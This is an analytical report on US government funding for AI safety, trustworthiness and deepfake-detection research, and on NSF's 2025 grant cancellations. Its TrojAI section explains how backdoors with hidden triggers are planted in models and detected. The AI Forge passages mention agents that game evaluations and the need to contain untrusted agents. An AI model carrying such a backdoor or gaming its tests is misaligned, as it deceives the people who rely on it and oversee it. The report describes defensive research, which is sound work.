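Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was NSF's only programme in these years with AI safety as its main subject. NSF planned to spend $20 million on it, split equally between fiscal 2023 and 2024. Each year's $10 million would fund about nine awards, with up to five smaller "Foundation" projects and up to four larger "Synergy" projects. Nine awards at the maximum sizes would use the full $10 million. If the $20 million included the $5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for the programme, that money made up a quarter of the budget.

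In the first round, in 2023, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. The University of Pennsylvania took part in two of them. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reported that one was a Synergy project and the other a Foundation project. The 11 fall roughly into six topics:

| Topic | Projects | Planned research |
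|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and robots | 3 | A supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes (Princeton); a safe fallback controller (Illinois, South Carolina); rare crash scenarios for testing driving software (Virginia) |
| Autonomous systems in general | 2 | Learning in unknown environments without taking too much risk (Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley); checking a whole system's safety under uncertainty (Nebraska-Lincoln, Augusta) |
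| Reinforcement learning | 2 | Safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and reward (Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State); the same for systems that rely on perception (Pennsylvania) |
| Generative AI | 2 | Checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT (Harvard); testing and enforcing safety limits on what a model generates (UCLA, Illinois) |
| Power systems | 1 | Stress tests for rare events (Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley) |
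| Unfamiliar data | 1 | Detecting inputs unlike those in training (Wisconsin-Madison) |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, Pennsylvania's reinforcement learning project also involves robotics and could go in the first row. But only two of the 11 projects are about generative AI, however one sorts the rest. If those two were of average size, together they received about $2 million.

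The call itself was less focused on robots and vehicles. NSF said projects might need to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour. It also listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry of alignment researchers, among the failures it wanted to prevent. Open Philanthropy recorded its contribution under potential risks from advanced AI.

One likely reason for the result is that applicants had to define safety precisely and show how they would test it on a whole system, as control engineers already do. Timing probably mattered too, since the first deadline came only six months after ChatGPT's release. NSF does not publish rejected proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether few researchers proposed work on generative AI or reviewers preferred other projects.

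### The second round

The second round, which had a January 2024 deadline, included at least one substantial project on language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois. Developers often ask people to label whether a model's answers are safe, but labelling is slow and the labellers disagree. Zhao and Zhang proposed measures that a computer could calculate from the answers. To detect inconsistent and invented answers, they planned to use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that measures how much change it takes to turn one distribution into another.

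Their project aimed for models that recognise unfamiliar situations and respond suitably, stay logically consistent across similar questions, and serve the user's aims without giving false or misleading information. Where a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, the researchers could adjust them to make unsafe answers less likely. For closed models, they planned to improve the answers through repeated prompting.

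Other second-round money went to the programme's more usual subjects. A Purdue team won an award to test self-driving software. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* announced $400,000 for Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, whose project combines learning that builds a model of how a system behaves with learning directly from experience. CPS-VO lists the project as collaborative research, so $400,000 may be only Georgia Tech's part of the budget.

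ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by investigators from both rounds at a February 2025 meeting of the programme's grant holders. Eleven match projects from NSF's 2023 announcement, nine probably come from the second round, and one, by Claire Tomlin of UC Berkeley, could belong to either. Only one of the nine, Zhao's, clearly belongs to a project on large language models. The subjects of the others include robots that help older people live at home, teams of cooperating machines, and ways to make an AI agent follow human norms.

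Three of the 20 projects (11 from the first round and these nine) clearly concern generative AI. The count is approximate because a talk's title may not cover the whole project, and some second-round teams may not have spoken. Even so, the second round does not seem to have shifted the programme much towards language models.

The organisers wanted to broaden the workshop, so they invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing as well as grant holders. The posters included work on tricking robots controlled by language models into unsafe actions. *Science of Safe AI* described the 2023 and 2024 calls as the programme's "first two iterations", which suggests that the participants expected more, but NSF has since archived the programme.

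### Fairness in AI and the institute for trustworthy AI

In 2019, NSF and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for a joint programme called Fairness in AI. The grants paid for research on bias in AI systems and related subjects, such as how to explain a system's decisions. The combined total of up to $20 million was about the same as for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

The institute's full name is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS). The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell as partners. It began in 2023 with $20 million over five years from NSF and NIST. TRAILS studies how the public can take part in designing and governing AI, as well as technical methods, so not all of its budget goes to the kind of research the federation counted.

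Averaged over their planned durations, Fairness in AI provides about $7 million a year, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems $10 million and TRAILS $4 million. The total, about $21 million, is close to the federation's figure for dedicated programmes, but it overstates public spending. Excluding Amazon's half of Fairness in AI and Open Philanthropy's contribution to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems leaves about $15 million a year. The total also overstates the new money available in any one year, because Amazon's three-year commitment was ending as the other two programmes began.

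### Trustworthiness research in general programmes

NSF also funds trustworthiness research through programmes that do not mention trustworthiness. For example, it gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform on which researchers can examine the internal computations of large language models. University researchers previously lacked this kind of access to the most advanced models. The grant is nearly as large as the total awarded in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

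One award can also change a count substantially. At the 2 per cent share that the federation found, interpretability would receive about $7 million of CISE's planned AI spending for 2024. Counting the whole Northeastern award as interpretability spending in a single year could more than double that year's figure. But the federation's rules place general research resources under capabilities, so applying them strictly might exclude the platform from trustworthiness research.

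Smaller awards are easier to overlook. NSF's *OpenTrustLLM* is a $300,000 project at Lehigh University that began in August 2025. It aims to bring scattered methods for judging the trustworthiness of language models into one open-source system, and its funding came through a programme for open-source software. Another $300,000 award, NSF's *Evaluation Concepts for Assessing and Improving Large Language Models*, supports research on whether models' answers are factual, informative and safe. The "RI" in its full title stands for Robust Intelligence, a general NSF programme for AI research, so searching programme names for "robust" would return many awards unrelated to robustness.

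NSF continued to fund such work after the federation's study ended, and some of it now deals with language models. These examples are too few to show whether the share has risen or fallen since 2022.

### Budget and open calls in 2026

The budget documents give lower figures for AI than the "over $700 million" a year on NSF's overview page. NSF planned to spend $636 million on AI in fiscal 2024 and requested $655 million for fiscal 2026. The page does not explain the difference, which may come from a different year or a broader definition of AI. Even combined with the federation's "nearly $800 million", these figures do not show that NSF has steadily cut AI research.

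Under the 2026 request, CISE's AI budget would have fallen by 17 per cent, from $342 million in 2024 to $285 million, while biology's would have risen from $20 million to $50 million and the earth sciences' from $2 million to $24 million. CISE's share of NSF's AI spending would have fallen from 54 per cent to 43 per cent. If trustworthiness had kept its 10 to 15 per cent of CISE's AI money, it would have received $28 million to $43 million, about $6 million to $9 million less than in 2024, even though NSF's total for AI would have grown. The request listed explainability and robustness among the subjects NSF would support but gave no amount for either.

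The same request would have cut NSF's whole budget by more than half. AI was one of the request's three priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress rejected most of the cut and reduced the budget by $310 million, or 3 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* reports a resulting budget of $8.75 billion, including $7.18 billion for research, enough for nearly 10,000 new awards.

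Congress also told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5 per cent from its 2024 level, according to the *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association that campaigns for social science funding. This gives some protection to CISE's overall budget, but none specifically to AI research within CISE or to trustworthiness research within AI. Existing grants are not entirely secure either, since NSF terminated some in 2025.

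The administration again proposed deep cuts for the following year. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes $3.96 billion in discretionary money (the part Congress sets each year), less than half the 2026 budget. It keeps AI at $655 million, about a sixth of the proposed discretionary total. The overview says this money would support next-generation AI systems, scientific discovery and economic growth, and its paragraph on AI does not mention safety or trustworthiness. The request would also close the social science directorate, which planned to spend $12 million on AI in 2024, and move some of its grants elsewhere in NSF.

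NSF appears to have no open programme devoted to AI safety. It has archived Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, Amazon's commitment to Fairness in AI has ended, and TRAILS is an existing award rather than a call for proposals. In August 2026, NSF announced 12 broad calls worth more than $1.5 billion for research across science and engineering. NSF says it will match the type and length of each grant to the research, with long awards for ambitious work and short grants for testing new ideas quickly.

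Broad calls could help researchers whose work on language models did not fit the requirements of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, because they could apply without first defining safety precisely for a whole system. But they would compete with every other kind of project, and no part of the budget would be set aside for them.

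## What have US defence and intelligence agencies paid for?

DARPA, which works for the US military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which works for the intelligence agencies, fund research on specific problems they want solved. NSF, by contrast, mostly lets researchers choose their own problems within a broad theme. Since 2016, DARPA and IARPA have paid for research on explaining AI systems, making them harder to deceive, and finding hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in them.

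### How the contracts work

A programme manager at the agency publishes a call for proposals with a specific technical goal. Several teams win contracts to pursue that goal by different methods, and other organisations test what they produce. The agency can change the task between phases. An NSF investigator, by contrast, usually designs the tests as well as the research.

The funding process can move quickly. DARPA (2024) posted its call for the AI Quantified programme on 4 June 2024 and asked for full proposals by 13 August. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records a resulting contract with SRI International, a research institute in California, on 15 May 2025.

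IARPA's programme on planted behaviour, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), had four contractor teams. Testers from NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories judged the teams. The testers were independent of the teams but not of the programme, since they co-wrote its final report with the teams and IARPA's programme manager.

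### Why the money is hard to trace

The Pentagon's public budget books break down DARPA's funding by programme, not by contract. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $69.2 million for "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis" in fiscal 2018, $96.9 million in 2019 and a request for $161.2 million in 2020. Much of the programme's description concerns machines that understand speech, answer questions and learn from experience, so these totals are a poor measure of spending on trustworthiness.

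It also leaves out some AI research. In 2019, for example, DARPA listed a $27 million programme on machine learning for radio signals under computer hardware. Programmes can move between budget lines as well. One hardware programme is listed with $18 million in 2018 and nothing afterwards because DARPA moved it to another part of the budget, which someone reading only the original line could mistake for a cut.

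Subcontracts make it hard to see who finally receives the money. SRI's TrojAI team included researchers at Boston University and Stony Brook University. If SRI held the contract and paid the universities from it, a search for awards to Boston University would miss the money unless it also covered subcontracts. Some work is also secret. HigherGov, a company that tracks government contracts, describes a DARPA budget line for classified programmes that are not detailed in the public documents.

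### Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy

DARPA launched Explainable AI in 2016. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the programme aimed to develop models that could explain their decisions and still predict accurately. It also aimed to help users understand a system's strengths and weaknesses and anticipate how it would behave.

The second aim required tests on people, because a user can find an explanation convincing and still wrongly predict what the system will do next. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the programme, has a chapter and an appendix on such tests.

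*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes what one funded team learned. The team found that many reinforcement learning agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and hard to explain. Human participants formed wildly wrong ideas of how the AI worked, and often kept them. Causal models could supply rich explanations, but it was not always clear how to present them. The team also concluded that explanations need close tailoring to the situation, so a single method is unlikely to work for all users. These are one team's lessons and do not measure how well the programme's explanations worked overall.

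DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme dealt with the safety of vehicles and other machines that contain learning components. Much less public information is available about it. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) counted it as a success, along with Explainable AI, TrojAI and GARD, a programme on deception. But Shipp and colleagues worked for defence and intelligence bodies and gave no test results for any of the four. TrojAI had only started that year.

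### GARD

DARPA invited proposals for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019. Researchers had shown that changes to an image or other input too small for a person to notice could make a model misclassify it. DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks that needed less and less knowledge of the target system and kept defeating new defences. GARD therefore sought better defences and a theory of what makes a system vulnerable or robust, according to DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's testing office.

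In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released the programme's testbed, datasets and software to the public. Shared tools like these let researchers test a defence against attacks its inventors did not choose.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. The 2024 request equalled what NSF planned to spend each year on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. DARPA also gave the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which can adapt them for military use. The tools are a concrete product, but their release does not show how much harder it became to fool a military system.

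### TrojAI

TrojAI has the most detailed public results of these programmes. A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, for example by tampering with its training data. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small patch in an image. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the trojan, which is a problem for an agency that uses models it didn't train. IARPA wanted to know whether an inspector could detect a trojan with only the finished model.

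The programme started in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of trojans. In each round, the testers built a collection of clean and poisoned models. The teams submitted detection software, and the testers ran it on models that the teams had never seen. A public leaderboard showed the scores, and outside researchers could also enter. The first rounds in 2020 used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text analysis, object detection, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, and large language models followed in April 2024.

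*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to find a trojan. One is to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights. This is fast and worked best on small models when the inspector had similar models for comparison, but became much less effective as models grew. The other is to work backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger. This takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

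Both had limits. Detectors often fitted the models in one round too closely and did worse on others, and a method that worked on images often failed on text. Clean models also caused false alarms. They can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those of a single team, but the gains did not always carry over to new data.

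The testers also tried to locate trojans inside language models. For 40 models, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise when a trojan was active. With the best layer for each trojan, the average score was 0.935, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of active from inactive cases. The average was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the unwanted response to come straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples containing the trigger, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would not have.

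A second experiment used sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more readable features. The testers compared one clean model with one poisoned model and could not identify a feature that corresponded to the trojan.

The teams could reduce the effect of a trojan but could not guarantee that they had removed it. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and because a trigger can be an abstract idea as well as a fixed phrase. The programme did not test reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters, so its results provide little direct evidence about the most advanced systems of 2026.

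### Did the contracts give clearer answers than grants?

TrojAI produced clearer results than a collection of separate grants probably would have. Every team worked on the same models, and the testers knew which ones contained trojans because they had planted them. The testers could show that a method failed on larger models or unfamiliar data, and they published those failures. NSF investigators, by contrast, write their own public accounts of their work and rarely run the same tests as one another.

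But the test also shaped the research, because teams put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors for each round. The planted trojans may not resemble those of a real attacker. The programme also chose its tasks in advance, so it added large language models late.

A contract for explainable AI research does not guarantee a clear answer, because the quality of an explanation depends on who reads it and what they need to decide. Trojan detection is easier to judge because testers can check whether a detector has found a planted trojan.

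A common test does not require contracts either. TrojAI's leaderboard accepted entries from researchers without a contract, though fewer outsiders took part than Reese and colleagues had hoped. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) proposes that government act as an "honest broker" for AI tools in cybersecurity, setting standards and running public comparisons while protecting companies' intellectual property. It cites GARD as one possible model. NSF could pay for a similar shared test and let its grantees keep choosing their own methods.

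### Programmes running in 2025 and 2026

DARPA's AI Quantified programme seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and when. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* compares current evaluations to quizzes for people and notes that a model may answer differently when someone merely rewords the question. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes two groups of teams, one developing the theory and the other testing it on AI models at scale. The software company Kitware, a contractor, is building benchmarks that change over time and include unusually hard examples, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*. The contracts date from 2025, so it is too early to judge whether such guarantees are possible for large models.

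A second programme tests the security of AI in military equipment. DARPA issued the call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, in March 2025. Unlike GARD, which built general tools, SABER looks for weaknesses in particular machines. Several contractors form a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA told bidders that another contractor would give the red team details of uncrewed ground and air vehicles for its exercises.

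The third, CLARA, combines machine learning, which is fast but opaque, with automated reasoning, which is slower but lets people check each step. Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that systems must explain their results logically and still handle large problems. Granted AI, a grant-search service, lists a limit of $2 million per award over 24 months and says all software must be open source. Proposals were due in April 2026.

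### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", led by DARPA in collaboration with NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, then opened the resulting programme, AI Forge, to universities in June.

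DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, five for each of the plan's three subjects. Several come close to alignment research. One concerns systems that pursue the wrong goal, because the developers specified it badly or because what a system learned in training fails in a new situation. Another is to develop secure environments that can contain an AI agent even if it can't be trusted. A third is to design tests that an agent cannot game by recognising that it is being evaluated. These topics were only a small part of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

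The sums are modest so far. In its request for information, DARPA described projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's website, gives a limit of $1.5 million per project for the first round, excluding computing costs. If DARPA funded five projects at that limit every six months, it would spend $15 million a year, 50% more than NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. In August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

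AI Forge mixes features of grants and contracts. University researchers propose the projects, but they must address one of DARPA's challenges, pitch their plans to a council and demonstrate their results after 12 months. The non-profit Riverside Research pays the universities through subcontracts, so an award database may show Riverside as the recipient. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project. The one-year limit is better suited to research that builds on existing methods than to work that needs the three or four years of a typical NSF grant.

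The challenges will change about every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second round, which adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, and a new challenge on controlling AI systems that do research on their own. Frequent revision should help the programme avoid a late start on language models like TrojAI's, but it could also make results harder to compare between rounds.

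DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. Ordinary customers also want agents that follow instructions and resist attack, so the argument is more convincing for the problem of stopping agents from leaking data between classification levels.

### What military aims leave out

None of AI Forge's 15 challenges is about fairness. Shipp and colleagues had included fairness and privacy among six parts of trustworthy AI, but neither was the main subject of the four programmes they praised. A funder that wants research on bias in housing or lending decisions cannot rely on defence agencies to pay for it.

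Military programmes also tend to study how to explain AI systems to the people who operate them. AI Forge aims to help people understand a system well enough to supervise it and predict its failures. By contrast, a tenant turned down by a housing authority's software needs to know why and how to challenge the decision.

A military funder may assume that it will use a technology. One AI Forge challenge concerns systems that keep learning after deployment, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them misleading data. DARPA starts from the view that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, so it asks researchers to make such systems secure. A civilian funder could also ask whether anyone should deploy them.

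## How much was spent on detecting fabricated content, and what was cut?

DARPA has been one of the main public funders of detection research. By November 2018 it had spent about $68 million on technology for spotting manipulated images and video, according to CBC News. That is more than three times what NSF later planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF paid for smaller university projects on detection and on how falsehoods spread online. In 2025 it cancelled many of these, along with a much larger number of grants on education and diversity. At a rough estimate, 10 to 20 of the cancelled grants were for detecting AI-made content.

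### Media Forensics and Semantic Forensics

DARPA began its Media Forensics programme in 2016 to develop software that could check images and video automatically, because analysts could not inspect them all by hand. The contractors looked for three kinds of evidence. Digital evidence lies in the pixels, such as a patch whose graininess does not match the rest of the picture. Physical evidence is a violation of the laws of nature, such as shadows that fall in different directions. Semantic evidence is a conflict with outside information, such as sunshine in a photograph supposedly taken during a storm. NIST tested the contractors' software, as it later helped to do for TrojAI.

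Its successor, Semantic Forensics, started around 2020 and added text and audio. Compressing or resizing a file can erase traces of manipulation in the pixels, so the new programme concentrated on errors of meaning. Besides detecting fabricated content, contractors had to work out whether an item really came from its supposed source and whether someone had made it to deceive. Judging intent is probably the hardest of these tasks, since the same software can produce both a parody and a fraud.

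In March 2024, DARPA published a catalogue of open-source tools from its Semantic Forensics programme and announced a public challenge on recognising AI-generated images. Anyone can build on the tools, but a detector may miss fakes newer than those it was trained on.

Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark released in March 2025, tests detectors on images, audio and video that circulated in 2024. Older benchmarks mostly used fakes that researchers had made or collected for the purpose. Leading open-source detectors scored 50 per cent lower on video, 48 per cent lower on audio and 45 per cent lower on images than on those older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Both generators and detectors have changed since then, so these results are only weak evidence of how well detectors would work on fakes in late 2026.

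### What NSF funded, and why it stopped

Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, describes four of the grants that NSF cancelled. One funded the Rochester Institute of Technology to design a tool for detecting AI-generated photos and videos. The other three projects studied people more than media files. A Kent State University project looked at how malicious actors pose as ordinary users on social media. Lisa Fazio of Vanderbilt University studied how repeating a lie reinforces it, and Marshall Van Alstyne's team at Boston University looked for ways to encourage users to check the sources of what they post.

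The cancellations began on 18 April 2025, the day Sethuraman Panchanathan, then director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), announced new priorities. The NSF's *Statement of NSF priorities* (2025) requires efforts to broaden participation in science to be open to all Americans and not to favour some groups over others. The accompanying questions and answers listed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice, and misinformation among the subjects of the terminated awards, and AI among the administration's priorities. A project on detecting AI-made fakes could therefore fall under both AI, a priority, and misinformation, a subject of terminated awards.

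NSF's grant conditions let it end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities, even if the researcher has done nothing wrong. In *New York v. National Science Foundation*, a lawsuit by 16 states, the judge summarised NSF's sworn account of how it chose which grants to end (Cronan, 2025). An internal panel reviewed awards that NSF had identified "through keywords searches and analytics". NSF then sent nearly identical termination letters, generally on Fridays, for about four weeks.

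A keyword search can select a project for something other than its main subject. Congress requires NSF to consider each proposal's broader impacts, and one of the seven goals Congress set for those impacts is to expand the participation of women and underrepresented groups. An abstract about robust computer vision might therefore mention outreach to these groups in its last paragraph. Eric Wustrow of the University of Colorado Boulder, who studied ways to get around censorship in China, suggested to Myers that officials might have seen the word "censorship" and misunderstood it.

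NSF told researchers it would not consider appeals of the terminations. It also waived the public account of outcomes that it normally requires at the end of a project, and changed each award's end date to the date of termination. Someone who later finds such an award in the database may see a short project with no results and not know why.

### Why the totals differ

Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* used a leaked spreadsheet to report on the first wave of cancellations. The spreadsheet listed around 430 grants worth about $328 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, announced 402 cancelled grants and $233 million in savings.

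The difference in the number of grants explains little of the $95 million gap. The grants on the spreadsheet averaged about $763,000, so 402 grants of that size would be worth $307 million, which leaves $74 million of the gap unexplained. The most likely reason is that the spreadsheet listed the awards' face value, while DOGE counted only money researchers had not yet spent. If so, about three-quarters of the money was still unspent.

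The difference between a grant's face value and its unspent balance affects all the later totals too. Suppose a university wins $600,000 for three years and spends it evenly, but NSF ends the grant halfway through. The face value is $600,000, but the government saves only $300,000. The smaller figure is the better measure of the money the researchers lost. However, it can understate the loss to research, because the first $300,000 may have paid for a dataset that nobody will now use.

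The number of cancelled grants rose quickly after the first wave. By mid-May, Myers reported more than 1,400 cancelled grants worth over $1 billion, citing a list by Scott Delaney, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Noam Ross, who runs a non-profit software foundation. NSF said in its sworn statement that it had terminated 1,665 grants by 28 May, but the states said in their complaint that NSF's public list had 1,752 on 27 May. Cronan included both numbers in the opinion without explaining the difference of 87.

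The states valued the lost funding at more than $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Funding*, the Oregon Department of Justice's page tracking their lawsuit. That is about $800,000 for each of the 1,752 grants on NSF's list, close to the average in the first wave. The total therefore grew mostly because more grants were cancelled, not because people valued the grants differently.

Grant Witness, a tracking project that Ross helped develop, combines government records with reports from researchers. *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution* (Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami, 2025), by three students at George Washington University, uses its data and reports a still higher count of 1,986 NSF terminations. These peaked in May and rose again in July. The July rise probably includes University of California grants that NSF suspended on July 30, since Grant Witness tracks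 frozen grants as well as cancelled ones. A court later reversed those suspensions, so 1,986 is higher than the number of grants that stayed cancelled.

Using Grant Witness data, Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* found about $3 billion in unspent money across more than 3,800 terminated or frozen grants from NSF and the National Institutes of Health. This total is not comparable with the $1.4 billion figure, which covers only NSF and is based on a different way of valuing grants. The largest NSF loss was $9 million in unspent money for the hub of a programme to make the scientific workforce more diverse.

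### How many concerned AI detection or fairness?

Most of the terminated grants were about other subjects. Tarar and colleagues' keyword search classified 1,357 of the 1,986, or 68 per cent, as focused on DEI. In CISE, the share was 57 per cent. NSF's education directorate accounted for 813 terminations.

These categories do not separate out detection research. Myers reported that "scores" of the first 1,400 or so cancelled grants concerned online content. If that means 40 to 100 grants, they made up about 3 to 7 per cent of the total. The proportion was similar in the first wave, in which Nextgov/FCW counted nearly two dozen grants, about 5 per cent, on disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled machines, and a cybersecurity scholarship programme.

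Only some of these grants dealt with AI-made content. Myers describes five projects on online content, counting Wustrow's, and one of them was for detecting AI fakes. If the same share of 40 to 100 grants were for detection, there would be 8 to 20 such grants, with a total face value of $6 million to $15 million at the first wave's average size. Perhaps $5 million to $12 million of that would be unspent. But journalists choose examples to interest readers, not at random, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large.

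Fairness is harder to estimate because an abstract about biased algorithms is likely to contain words such as "equity", so a keyword search would probably classify it as DEI. The Federation of American Scientists' figures, which put fairness at 2 per cent of CISE's AI money, suggest an upper limit. If fairness also made up 2 per cent of CISE's roughly 1,000 possible AI awards a year, it would receive at most 20 new awards a year. With grants lasting three or four years, 60 to 80 would be active at any time.

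Even if NSF had cancelled all those fairness grants, detection and fairness together would account for at most about 100 terminations, or 5 per cent of the total. The actual number was probably a few dozen. The estimate leaves out fairness research funded by other directorates and assumes that the share of fairness awards did not grow after 2022. A reliable count would require reading the abstracts, starting with CISE's. Relying on the DEI label would miss most of the detection grants and mix the fairness grants with projects on who gets to study science.

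### The free-speech argument

NSF said it would not support research aimed at combating misinformation "that could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans to promote a preferred account of public issues. It cited a presidential action of 20 January 2025. According to Myers, many conservatives believe the government used university researchers as proxies to get platforms to restrict what people posted.

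The researchers replied that this confuses studying misinformation with deciding what to remove. Technology companies made those decisions under their own policies, for example when they suspended Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Van Alstyne said his team's research was not censorship. Myers found no evidence that any of the studies led to censorship, and the abstracts that The New York Times reviewed contained no calls for it.

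NSF's wording does not require such evidence, because it covers research that *could* be used against protected speech, and almost any detector could be. A platform might automatically hide everything a detector flags, including satire and genuine footage it misclassifies. If 100 of 10,000 videos were fake, a detector that correctly classified 90 per cent of both fake and real videos would flag 90 fakes and 990 real videos, so more than nine in ten flagged videos would be genuine.

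That is a good reason to worry about how platforms use detectors, but not to stop funding research on them. Research could reduce the false alarms, and platforms can use weak detectors whether or not NSF pays for better ones. The free-speech argument is also weaker for deepfakes than for political claims, because a deepfake detector estimates only whether software made or altered a file. Deciding whether a claim about a vaccine or an election is misinformation requires judging what is true.

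The policy affects new projects as well as old ones. NSF returns proposals that do not fit its priorities without completing their review, sometimes after experts have assessed them. It told applicants there was no list of words to avoid. However, researchers who know that NSF used keyword searches to select grants for termination have an obvious reason to leave "misinformation" out of their abstracts. If they do, later counts of this research will show a larger fall than took place.

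### What the courts restored

Courts have restored grants for some University of California researchers, but not for most other researchers. In June 2025, six of the university's researchers sued on behalf of their colleagues, and a federal judge in San Francisco ordered NSF and two other agencies to reinstate their grants while the case continued. NSF reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions by 30 June. It made the unspent money available again but did not extend the awards' end dates to make up for lost time.

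NSF suspended more of the university's grants a month later. In *Thakur v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cancelled the suspensions because NSF had again used a form letter without giving reasons specific to each grant.

The original order protected two overlapping groups: researchers who had received such form letters, and researchers whose grants the agencies had ended under two executive orders against DEI. *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling of 26 May, kept the protection only for the second group. The Supreme Court had decided in August 2025, in a case about medical research grants, that claims like the first group's are essentially about contracts. The first group's claim therefore probably belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant.

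For the DEI group, the appeal judges relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They reasoned that a government may choose which programmes to fund but may not single out grants within a programme to suppress views it dislikes. They noted that NSF seemed to have targeted grants containing words such as "equity" and "justice".

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, government lawyers Sauer, Shumate and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argued that agencies routinely consider viewpoints when they award competitive grants, and that new presidents often end grants that no longer fit their priorities. They put the undisbursed money at stake at tens of millions of dollars. On 16 November 2026 the Court declined to hear the appeal, and no justice publicly dissented, as Whitehurst (2026) reported in *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over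 DEI funding cuts*. The refusal leaves the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place without deciding the free-speech question. The lawsuit continues in San Francisco, where the government has asked the judge to rule in its favour, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*.

The ruling is probably more useful to fairness researchers than to detection researchers. NSF may well have cancelled a project on biased algorithms under the DEI orders. But it based its misinformation policy on a separate presidential action on free speech, so a detection grant ended under that policy would probably fall outside the remaining protection, even at the University of California. A detection researcher could still argue that NSF was punishing a viewpoint, but the Ninth Circuit stressed that "DEI" and "environmental justice" express a point of view, which is harder to say of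 software for recognising fake video.

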